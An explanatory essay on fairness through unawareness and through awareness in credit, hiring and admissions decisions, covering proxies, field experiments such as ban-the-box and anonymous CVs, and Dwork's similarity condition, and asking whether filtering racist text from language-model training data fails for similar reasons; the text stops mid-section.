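# Fairness through awareness and through unawareness, and whether the argument extends to harmful moral perspectives

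## Protected attributes, language models and the question that links them

Fairness through unawareness means withholding a trait such as race or sex from a decision-making model, in the hope that the model then cannot discriminate by it. In fairness through awareness, the people who build the model use explicit information about groups, or about which individuals are relevantly alike, to find and correct unfair treatment. The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues named the awareness approach in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), where they called ignoring the trait "fairness through blindness".

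Both ideas come from work on decisions such as lending, hiring and university admission. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a choice that looks similar. They can try to keep racist and other harmful perspectives out of a model's training text, or let the model learn what those perspectives are and train it to handle them well.

### A loan decision as a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to a category based on known facts about the case. For example, a bank reviewing a loan application knows the applicant's income, debts and payment history, but not whether the applicant will repay. The classifier uses those facts to predict whether the applicant will repay, and the bank lends or declines based on the prediction.

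In the standard notation, X is the known facts (the features), Y is the outcome (1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not) and Ŷ = f(X) is the guess. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses this notation. Most classifiers compute a score and then apply a cut-off to it. Ideally the score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who repay.

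The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. It is one half if both cost the same, but in lending a default can lose the bank the sum it lent, while a good loan earns only the interest. Suppose, as the chapter does for illustration, that a default costs six times the profit on a repaid loan. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then earns, on average, p − 6(1 − p) times the profit on a repaid loan, which is above zero only if p is greater than 6/7, or about 86%. So the bank turns away applicants with a score at which 80% would repay.

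Banks rarely need to write the scoring rule by hand, because a learning algorithm can search for the function that best fits their records of past borrowers' features and outcomes. The algorithm will use any pattern that helps to predict repayment, whether or not anybody intended it to. The bank also has to decide what counts as repaying. In a Federal Reserve data set that the same chapter analyses, with scores and outcomes for 174,047 people, borrowers who fell 90 days behind on a single account were recorded as having a bad outcome, even if they later paid in full.

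### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute, written A in the notation above, is a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. By contrast, a lender may refuse people for having too much debt, because the purpose of screening applicants is to sort them by risk.

The attributes the law protects vary with the activity. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and banned penalising people for using their consumer rights. This history comes from *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also protects disabled people and families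 with children. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, explains that the law protects these traits because American institutions had long used them to hold whole groups down.

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) defines both for credit. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected attribute, such as when a lender demands a higher credit score from women than from men. Disparate impact means producing different outcomes across groups, even with a rule that never mentions the attribute. For example, a lender refuses every mortgage under $100,000, and most of the people it turns away are Black because homes in their neighbourhoods cost less.

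The plaintiff in a disparate-impact case has to show both a gap between groups and a particular practice that causes it. The lender may then offer a business justification, for instance that small mortgages don't cover the fixed cost of processing them. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice, perhaps a modest fee, would serve the same purpose with less disparity. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect. Part of the doctrine's appeal is that it can catch hidden intent of that kind. It can also catch unintended disparities that have no justification.

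Whether US credit law still recognises disparate impact is now in dispute. Regulators accepted disparate-impact claims for decades, relying on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, though the Supreme Court never ruled on the point. In April 2026 the CFPB reversed its position and issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims, noting that the act's text contains no language about effects. The rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would agree. On 29 October two organisations sued to stop the changes, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Disparate-impact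 claims are more secure in housing law, since the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Researchers use "disparate impact" for the pattern itself, whether or not it is lawful.

### Base rates and statistical parity

A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. If 80 of every 100 applicants in group a would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 in group b would, the base rates of repayment are 80% and 60%.

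Statistical parity holds when a classifier accepts the same share of every group: the lender approves half the applicants from group a and half from group b. As a formula,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses another common name for it, demographic parity. Real lenders seldom accept groups at exactly equal rates, so researchers often allow some difference. One version requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, which resembles a rule of thumb from disparate-impact law.

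When base rates differ between groups, a classifier has to make mistakes to satisfy parity. If 80% of group a and 60% of group b would repay a loan, a lender with a perfect classifier approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes but violates parity, and it also fails the 80% version, since 60 is only 75% of 80. To reach parity at 70%, the lender would have to refuse ten people who would repay out of every hundred in group a, and approve ten who would default out of every hundred in group b. Lecturers at the University of Toronto teach the more general result that several common definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once unless the base rates are equal.

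Even a perfect classifier can be unfair, because base rates reflect what happened in a particular society. Many Black veterans of the Second World War never applied for government-backed mortgages because they knew they would be refused. Their families then missed the rise in house prices that made white families richer. Families with less wealth are less able to keep up their payments through a bad year, so a classifier that predicts repayment perfectly will reproduce the effects of that history.

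Parity can also allow unfair treatment. A lender could approve 60% of applicants in each group while choosing carefully in group a and at random in group b. Group b would then default more often, and its members would acquire a bad record because of the lender's carelessness. Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because, in several examples they gave, parity holds but individuals are still treated in blatantly unfair ways.

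### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce text, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds the token to the passage and predicts again. Predicting the next token is formally a classification task like the bank's, but with many thousands of categories instead of two.

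Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token a little more probable. The algorithm is designed to reduce the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens), which contains no term for truth or decency. A model that has learned how segregationists argue will predict the next line of a segregationist's speech better than one that has not, so pretraining favours learning how they argue, just as it favours learning the rules of chess from books about chess.

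After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it might produce an answer or three more questions, since both follow questions on the web. To make the model useful, developers post-train it on examples of good replies, then have it produce its own replies and reinforce the ones that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. Most of the way an assistant responds to users, including its refusals, comes from post-training, but post-training builds on whatever the model learned in its initial training.

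Filtering comes before both stages and removes selected documents from the text used in the first. Developers might use a classifier to score each page for racial hatred and drop every page above some cut-off, but like the lender, they must decide where to set it. A strict filter may remove a historian's account of a lynching along with the pamphlet that called for it, while a lax one lets the pamphlet through. Filtering prevents a document from directly affecting the model, whereas post-training can only adjust a model that has already learned from it.

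### What makes a moral perspective harmful

A moral perspective is an outlook from which a person judges who deserves consideration, what counts as a wrong, and which excuses are good. Whoever holds it can judge cases that nobody has raised before, so it is more than a single statement. A perspective is harmful if it would justify serious wrongs against others.

Racial supremacism is an uncontroversial example of a harmful moral perspective. A white supremacist believes that white people rank above everyone else, and it is easy to predict from this what he will think of a Black family buying a house on a white street, or of a Black citizen registering to vote. The southern United States wrote such judgments into law for roughly 75 years. The law chapter, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, describes a system that segregated schools, restaurants and hotels and kept nearly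 all Black people from voting. Elsewhere in the country, property owners signed contracts never to sell or rent to anyone who was not white, and banks withheld mortgages from particular neighbourhoods, citing risk. The contracts, voting rules and lending maps had few words in common, but the same outlook was behind them.

The definition has borderline cases because people disagree about which wrongs are serious and who counts as a victim. They can agree that racial supremacism meets the definition without settling those disputes.

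Knowing an outlook is also different from sharing it. A historian of the segregated South need not be a segregationist to predict how a registrar in 1920s Louisiana would have treated a Black man trying to register to vote. For a language model, the corresponding distinction is between modelling a perspective (representing it well enough to recognise it and predict its judgements) and acting on it when answering a user. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably training can keep the two separate.

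### The question

Deleting race from a lending model's inputs often fails to end unequal treatment, because other features, such as postcode, can carry the same information. Filtering racism out of a language model's training text is also an attempt to remove a problem by removing data. Does it fail for the same reasons? The answer depends partly on whether a model can learn a racist outlook from the ordinary text that remains, and partly on whether a model that has learned the outlook is easier to correct than one that has not.

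## Why hiding a protected attribute often fails

A lending model is unaware of race if it computes its prediction as Ŷ = f(X) and the features X exclude race, the attribute A. Tschantz noted in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that few computer scientists favour this approach, because a learning algorithm can in effect reconstruct race from the remaining features.

Unawareness does guarantee something. Two applicants with the same income, debts and postcode get the same score whatever their race, because f has nothing else to go on. But the guarantee only covers people whose features match, and groups usually differ in their features. The average score in group a is

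E[f(X) | A = a] = Σₓ f(x) · P(X = x | A = a),

where the sum runs over every combination of features. Deleting race takes it out of f. It does nothing to the other factor, the share of group a that has each combination, so if more of group a than of group b live in a postcode that f scores highly, the averages will differ.

Deleting a protected attribute can fail in three ways. The model may recover the attribute from other features. A feature may mean different things in different groups, making the model's predictions less accurate for some of them. And without a record of the attribute, nobody can check how the groups fare.

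### Recovering group membership from a postcode

Suppose a town has two groups of 500 people, a and b, who would repay loans at the same rate wherever they live. The northern postcode has 450 people from group a and 50 from group b, and the southern postcode has the reverse, so the postcode matches group membership for 90% of residents. In both postcodes, past lenders approved 60% of group a and 30% of group b. A bank trains a model to predict those past approvals from the postcode alone.

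| Postcode | Group a | Group b | Past approvals | Model's score | Decision at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 | 270 + 15 = 285 | 57% | approve everyone |
| South | 50 | 450 | 30 + 135 = 165 | 33% | refuse everyone |

The bank therefore approves 90% of group a and 10% of group b. This gap of 80 percentage points is larger than the 30-point gap left by lenders who could see the group and discriminated by it, even though the model was never given the group. Much of the harm comes from the cut-off, which turns a modest difference in scores into approval for one postcode and rejection for the other. A weaker match between postcode and group would also do harm. If the postcode matched group membership for only 70% of people, the scores would be 51% and 39%, and the bank would approve 70% of group a and 30% of group b.

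The example depends on what the bank chose to predict. Both groups repay equally often in both postcodes, so a model trained on a fair record of repayments would have scored north and south alike. A stand-in for group membership does this kind of harm when group membership itself helps predict the target, which is common. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that race and sex help predict many of the outcomes that banks and employers care about, and that the law still restricts their use.

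Adding group membership back to the inputs would not by itself fix the town's problem. The model would learn the old approval rates exactly, 60% and 30%, and the bank would approve all of group a and nobody in group b. To fix the problem, someone would also have to use the attribute to change the rule.

Deleting the postcode too may not help much. Hellman argues that if the law banned postcodes, the algorithm would find other features that track race slightly less well, and if the law banned those, it would find more. Features that each look harmless can also reveal group membership when combined. If eleven yes-or-no features each match group membership for 70% of people, and are independent within each group, a majority vote among them identifies the right group for about 92% of people, which is better than the postcode did.

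Dwork and colleagues used the term "redundant encoding" for the general problem that information in the deleted column is also present elsewhere in the data. They listed it as a successful attack on fairness through blindness, since a company can replace an open test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Redlining, where banks refuse services to whole neighbourhoods, is the familiar example. They also worried about online advertising. A 2010 newspaper report had described how a tracking network sorted people into 66 market segments by their browsing, location and shopping, and how Capital One used those segments to choose which credit card to show them.

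Dwork and colleagues thought that deleting a few fields from a profile would hide very little if months or years of online activity remained available. Removing a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook data would almost surely not conceal that he is gay. An informal study had already found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could reveal that he was. The user, the advertising network and the advertiser may all be unaware that the remaining data encode the trait.

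### What counts as a proxy

A proxy, in the loosest sense, is any permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Tschantz separates two claims that people often confuse. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that the two are correlated, so zip code can be used to guess race with varying accuracy. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a causal claim, because it implies that zip code helps determine the score.

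An auditor can test the causal claim by changing only the postcode on an application and checking whether the score changes. Comparing average scores between postcodes is not enough, because a model that uses only income will give higher scores in richer postcodes even though changing the postcode on the form would have no effect. In the notation of causal inference, P(Ŷ = 1 | P = p) and P(Ŷ = 1 | do(P = p)) generally differ. The first describes people who have the feature value p, along with everything that tends to go with it. The second describes what happens when someone sets the feature to p and leaves the others unchanged.

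If correlation alone made a feature a proxy, an auditor could call almost any feature a proxy, because so many are associated with race or sex to some degree. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing". Legal scholars and philosophers have proposed stricter tests, which Hellman sorts into statistical, historical and intentional accounts.

The statistical account she discusses at most length comes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. They count a feature as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer from using genetic information, and its algorithm instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with the genes, so it is a proxy. The account has more trouble with redlining. Real postcodes also correlate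 with wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after a statistician controlled for race, and by this test they would not be proxies for race.

Historical accounts handle redlining better. They treat a postcode as a proxy for race because past discrimination explains why the two go together. But they probably don't count membership in the support group as a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would want each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defends a historical account on which a proxy need not correlate with the protected attribute today. Tschantz disagrees, and would not call a feature a proxy if it could not be used to recover the attribute.

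On an intentional account, whether a feature is a proxy depends on why somebody chose it. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1979, in a case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. Nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Hellman observes that under this test machine learning involves almost no proxies, because hardly anyone directs an algorithm to exclude a group.

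Whether the imaginary town's postcodes count as proxies depends on the account. They do under Prince and Schwarcz's test, because within each group past lenders approved the same share of people in the north and the south. On a historical account, the answer depends on why the groups live apart. On an intentional account, the postcodes are proxies only if the bank picked them to keep group b out. Hellman doubts that ordinary usage can settle the matter, and thinks the useful question is whether to treat a decision based on postcode as though it were based on race. The answer matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame and what a court should do, but less for whether deleting the protected attribute works, because the bank approves 10% of group b's applications whichever account is right.

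### Ban the box, and employers who guess

People can also fill in missing information from what they can still see. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications, often with a box to tick. By 2016, more than 100 US cities and counties and 23 states had some version of the policy. Supporters hoped it would help black men in particular, who are more likely to have a record.

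These laws hide the criminal record but leave race visible, such as through names, so they are not strictly a case of unawareness. Here the protected attribute is the proxy used to infer the hidden information, rather than the thing being inferred. Tschantz notes that the mathematics is the same in both directions, and the laws let researchers observe real employers before and after the record was hidden.

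For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly assigned whether each applicant had a felony conviction. The jobs were mostly in fast food, shops and other entry-level work. They then counted how many applicants each employer contacted.

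Most of these employers had never asked about convictions on the form. They served as a comparison group, so that a seasonal change in hiring would not look like an effect of the law.

The laws' supporters were right that a criminal record hurts an applicant's chances. Among employers that asked about records, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks than applicants with one. But at the companies that had to remove the question, the racial gap grew. White applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change, and Agan and Starr estimated that they received 43% more afterwards.

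An earlier draft, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), breaks down the callbacks at those companies. The last column subtracts the 1.3-point rise at the comparison employers over the same months.

| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Change beyond the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 points |
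| Black, with record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 points |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 points |
| White, with record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 points |

White men with records gained most, and black men without records, who could no longer prove they had none, lost most. This is what one would expect if employers who couldn't see records assumed that black applicants probably had one and white applicants probably did not.

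The guess was also a poor one. In a national survey that Agan and Starr used, 29.4% of black men aged 18 to 25 without a college degree had a conviction, against 24.7% of similar white men. Education predicted convictions far better. By age 25, 43% of young men with a GED, a certificate that replaces a high-school diploma, had a conviction, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. Agan and Starr also varied this credential on the applications, and employers gave it almost no weight. Employers making careful statistical inferences would have given it much more weight than the applicant's name.

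Agan and Starr applied the changes in the table to the survey's conviction rates and estimated that callbacks would fall by 1.7 points for black men and rise by 1.1 points for white men. This is despite black men being more likely to have records, which means the laws could in principle help them overall. The effect on employment is much less clear. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic link between the laws and the employment of less-educated men in any racial or ethnic group. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), re-examined an earlier finding that the laws reduced work among minority men. After correcting errors in the dates and coverage of the laws, it still found a reduction in one national survey but not in another.

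The laws may not even help people with records. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found modest signs that employers hired fewer people with certain convictions after such policies began. They suggest that employers may have relied more on other criteria that correlate with a record. The experiment is still good evidence that employers guess when they first sort applications, but only weak evidence about who gets hired.

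### When the same feature means different things

Hiding group membership from a model can cause errors even if the model cannot infer who belongs to which group. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but is unaware of this difference recruits economics students. It may take the same share of each group and still choose the minority's less talented members. Dwork and colleagues stress that these errors come from ignoring group membership.

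Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let the majority have 900 students and the minority 100, with half of each group in finance and half in engineering. In the majority, 80% of finance students and 20% of engineers are talented, and in the minority these figures are swapped. An employer who can't see the group learns a weighted average,

P(talented | finance) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

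and 0.26 for engineering. So it hires from finance. It takes exactly half of each group, which satisfies statistical parity, and 80% of its majority recruits are talented. Only 20% of its minority recruits are, while 40 of the 50 talented minority students sit in the engineering department. More data of the same kind would not help, because 0.74 is already the right answer to the question that the employer is able to ask. Nor is there any proxy to remove, since a student's subject gives no clue to the student's group.

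Something like this seems to have happened in a French trial of anonymous CVs. In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous applications, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the trial.

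The service invited firms of that size that had asked it to screen candidates to take part, and 62% agreed, 1,005 firms in all. Its staff picked suitable applicants for each vacancy. A random draw then decided whether the firm received ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details. *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the three economists belong, describes this design. The economists followed 1,268 applicants, and counted as minority candidates those who were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

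The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below everyone else's with ordinary CVs and 13 points below with anonymous ones. The hiring gap also widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews and made as many offers as before, so anonymity changed who got them.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. First, the firms had volunteered, and they were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. Anonymous CVs stopped them from identifying those candidates. Second, anonymous CVs removed context that helped firms interpret gaps in work history, which minority candidates had more often. Firms that could see who the candidate was seem to have made allowances for these gaps, since a year without work may reflect a shortage of jobs in the candidate's neighbourhood rather than a lack of ability.

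The firms in the trial volunteered, which limits how widely the result applies. Hiding names might well help when a hostile firm would use them to reject people. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* cautions that a compulsory scheme could therefore have turned out quite differently. The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial.

### Measuring a gap without the attribute

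Computing a gap in approval rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), requires knowing A. In the French trial, the firms that received anonymous CVs could not have learned from them that they were interviewing fewer minority candidates. The researchers could detect this because they had administrative records and survey answers that the firms had not seen.

So it matters who can't see the protected attribute. Dwork and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a trusted party holds the personal data and the company only states its preferences. They add that an auditor can use their method, which compares how a classifier treats people who are relevantly alike, to detect unfairness even when the classifier has no access to the data that define fairness. For example, a bank can hide race from its model but keep it in a separate file for checking, which becomes impossible only when no file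 records race.

Often it is. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, US rules have generally barred lenders from asking applicants their race. Auditors then have to estimate it, and a common method combines surname and address:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group).

Both factors come from census figures, and the formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. The auditor then counts each applicant fractionally, so somebody with a 90% chance of belonging to group a adds 0.9 to that group's total and 0.1 to the other's.

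How well this works depends on how the discrimination happened. Suppose an auditor in the imaginary town knows only that each postcode is 90% one group. For the bank's model, fractional counting gives approval rates of 90% and 10%, which is correct because the model decided only by postcode. The old lenders could see the group, and they approved 57% of applicants in one postcode and 33% in the other. For them, fractional counting gives 0.9 × 57% + 0.1 × 33% = 54.6% for group a and 35.4% for group b, a gap of about 19 points when the true gap was 30. The estimate misses differences in how the lenders treated neighbours from different groups, so it understates the most direct kind of discrimination.

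An auditor can avoid estimating anyone's group by sending out matched fictitious applicants, as Agan and Starr did, because the auditor then assigns the group. This catches lenders who treat similar people differently, so it would have quickly exposed the town's old lenders. The bank's model would pass the audit because it gives any two applicants from the same postcode the same answer, even though it turns away 90% of group b.

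## What awareness means and how it allows correction

In "Fairness through Awareness", Dwork and colleagues use "awareness" to mean knowing how similar any two people are for the task at hand. A protected attribute, such as race or sex, matters only if it helps to judge that similarity. The company making the decisions does not get to define similarity itself. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the measure, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to continual revision.

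### Treating similar people similarly

The principle that similar people should get similar treatment becomes a condition on the classifier:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

On the right, d(x, y) is the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike for this task to 1 if they are completely different. On the left, M(x) is the classifier's treatment of person x, given as a probability for each outcome, such as an 80% chance of a loan and a 20% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two such treatments are. One option for D is the statistical distance, ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|, where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and the sum runs over the outcomes a. With two outcomes, this is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If x has an 80% chance of a loan and y is at a distance of 0.1 from x, y's chance must be between 70% and 90%.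 Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

The lender uses a lottery because a fixed cut-off would violate the condition. An applicant just above the cut-off would certainly get the loan and one just below it certainly wouldn't, so D = 1 even though the two may be almost identical. Under the condition, the chance of approval has to change gradually from one applicant to the next.

The condition doesn't determine a classifier by itself, since giving everybody the same 50% chance always satisfies it. The company therefore also states a loss L(x, a), which is what it costs the company to give outcome a to person x. An algorithm then solves

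minimise E[L(x, a)], with a drawn from M(x), subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

For example, suppose a bank expects to earn $100 by lending to x and to lose $50 by lending to y, and the two are at a distance of 0.3. Without the condition, the bank would approve x and refuse y. Under the condition, their chances of approval can differ by at most 30 percentage points, so the bank's best policy is to always approve x and approve y 70% of the time, for an average profit of $65. If lending to y would lose $200 instead, its best policy is to never approve y and approve x only 30% of the time. The condition guarantees that similar people are treated similarly, but the treatment may be bad for both.

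The distance measure d takes group membership into account. In the earlier example, the minority's most talented students study engineering while the majority's study finance, so a good measure puts a minority engineering student close to a majority finance student. Nobody could construct that measure without knowing about the groups. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could estimate distances within a group, but that comparing people from different groups might take human insight. They suggested first building the measure for the general population, then using that insight to match each member of the protected group to the people they most resemble.

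The condition limits the gap between groups' approval rates but doesn't guarantee that the rates are equal. Suppose 80% of group a and 60% of group b would repay a loan, and the measure puts everyone who would repay at a distance of 0.5 from everyone who wouldn't. Making group b's distribution match group a's would mean moving 20% of group b's members a distance of 0.5. The approval rates can therefore differ by at most 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. The general form of this calculation gives the Earthmover distance, named after the work of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another.

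If two groups are far apart on the measure, the condition offers little protection. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that requires statistical parity, keeps the condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. This variant suits the view that the original measure misses potential that some people never had the resources to develop. On that view, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are more like the strongest members of the other group than they appear from their records.

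Dwork and colleagues called finding the measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and thought that any measure in use would probably be only society's best current approximation. The mathematics applies equally to a bad measure. If a regulator adopts credit scores as the measure, and those scores understate how reliably group b repays, a classifier can satisfy the condition and still treat group b unfairly.

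### Test scores and coaching

Suppose a university ranks applicants by their test scores. Applicants from group A have had coaching, which added 10 points to their scores without making them more able, and applicants from group B have had none. An A applicant scores 75 and a B applicant scores 70. The university ranks the A applicant higher, although the B applicant is more able, with an ability of 70 compared with 65.

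The university can correct the order by subtracting 10 points from each A score, but only if it knows which group each applicant is in and the effect of coaching. Suppose it doesn't know the groups, and half the applicants at every score come from group A. Its best estimate of ability is then five points below the score, which gives the two applicants 70 and 65 and leaves them in the wrong order. Any other adjustment that treats higher scores as better has the same problem, because 75 is more than 70.

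In the notation above, let d be the difference in ability divided by 100. An A applicant with a score of 75 is then at distance zero from a B applicant with a score of 65, so the classifier must give them the same chance of admission. Our two original applicants are at a distance of 0.05. The condition doesn't determine which of them should come first, because distance has no direction. The university's preference for able students, expressed in the loss, puts the B applicant ahead.

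Making this correction requires knowing about the 10 points as well as the group. Later exam results could reveal the 10 points. If A students do only as well at university as B students who scored 10 points lower, an algorithm given both the groups and the results can learn the difference. But if the university trains the algorithm on the decisions of past admissions officers who went by raw scores, the algorithm will learn to ignore the group as they did. A university that wanted to favour group A could even use the group data to give A applicants another 10 points. Knowing the group makes the correction possible, but whether it happens depends on what the algorithm predicts and how people use the prediction.

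Group membership can also be a crude guide to who had coaching. An applicant from group A who scored 70 without coaching, because her family couldn't afford it, would still drop to 60 under the rule. If the university had a record of who was coached, using that would be better than using group membership.

Other distortions can't be corrected with a fixed number of points. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers give men informative ratings but give every woman the lowest rating. A model without data on sex has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women's future sales. With enough data on later sales, a model that includes sex would learn to use the ratings for men and disregard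 them for women.

In that example the algorithm makes the correction without anyone asking for fairness, because the correction also makes its predictions more accurate. This works only if the later sales are a fair record. If the managers also steered the best clients to men, the women's sales would be low too, and the model would learn to predict low sales for women.

### Four uses of the attribute

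The university in the coaching example could use group membership at four different points.

| Use | What happens in the coaching example |
|---|---|
| Defining similarity | A panel decides that 75 in group A is equivalent to 65 in group B |
| Training | An algorithm uses the groups of past students to fit a scoring rule |
| Deciding | The university takes a new applicant's group into account in the score or the cut-off |
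| Auditing | A checker compares admission rates and later results between the groups |

These uses can be separated. For example, a developer can use group membership in training and then deliver a scoring rule that doesn't take it as an input. Defining similarity and deciding are harder to separate, since a classifier can't treat a 75 from group A like a 65 from group B unless its inputs include group membership or allow it to be inferred.

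The law is strictest about using race or sex to make decisions. In 1991 the US Congress amended its employment discrimination law to ban different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on job-related tests. The ban applies even if the employer's purpose is affirmative action, as Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*. Ho and Xiang (2020) warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that US courts would probably see many technical fixes for unfairness as "algorithmic affirmative action", which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts in university admissions cases had increasingly rejected formal, numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

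An audit requires a record of each applicant's group, but it doesn't change any individual decision by itself, so it can be justified even if treating applicants differently by group is not.

### Predicting college grades with and without race

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the value of race as an input using a US government survey that followed a national sample of students from the eighth grade, in 1988, until 2000. They trained algorithms on the 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college, to predict their college grades from what was known about them in high school. Then they simulated a college that picks its class from these students.

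One algorithm used race, another did not, and a third used data adjusted so that the average of every high-school measure was the same for black and white students. For each algorithm, the simulated college ranked black and white students on separate lists and could choose how far down each list to admit. Going further down the list of black students made the class more diverse, but also raised the share of students with a college grade average below 2.75.

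Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithms at the same academic standard, with 14% of the class below that average.

| Algorithm | Black share of the admitted class |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Adjusted data | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

The race-aware algorithm offered a better trade-off between diversity and grades than the others. The college was already using race to decide in all three cases, since it used separate lists, so the gain came from ranking students more accurately within each list. High-school measures such as test scores predicted college grades differently for black and white students, but the race-blind algorithm had to use them in the same way for both groups. It put some black students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the race-aware algorithm put in the safest tenth. A college relying on the race-blind algorithm would reject those students and admit weaker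 black students in their place.

The adjusted data did less well for a similar reason. Equalising averages is like subtracting 10 points from every coached applicant. It removes a constant difference between the groups, but it can't account for a test score meaning more in one group than in the other.

The sample has only 469 black students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It also leaves out people who never went to a four-year college, some of whom an admissions office would have to rank. But the result still shows that a race-blind model can harm the group that blindness is supposed to protect.

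The algorithm didn't decide how diverse the class should be. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that a preference for fairness should change how decision-makers use a prediction, not how they produce it. For example, they might set a different cut-off for each group.

### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

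As a compromise that might satisfy the law, many researchers use the protected attribute during training to push a model towards equal acceptance rates, but don't give the finished model the attribute as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that they often do worse than openly using the attribute.

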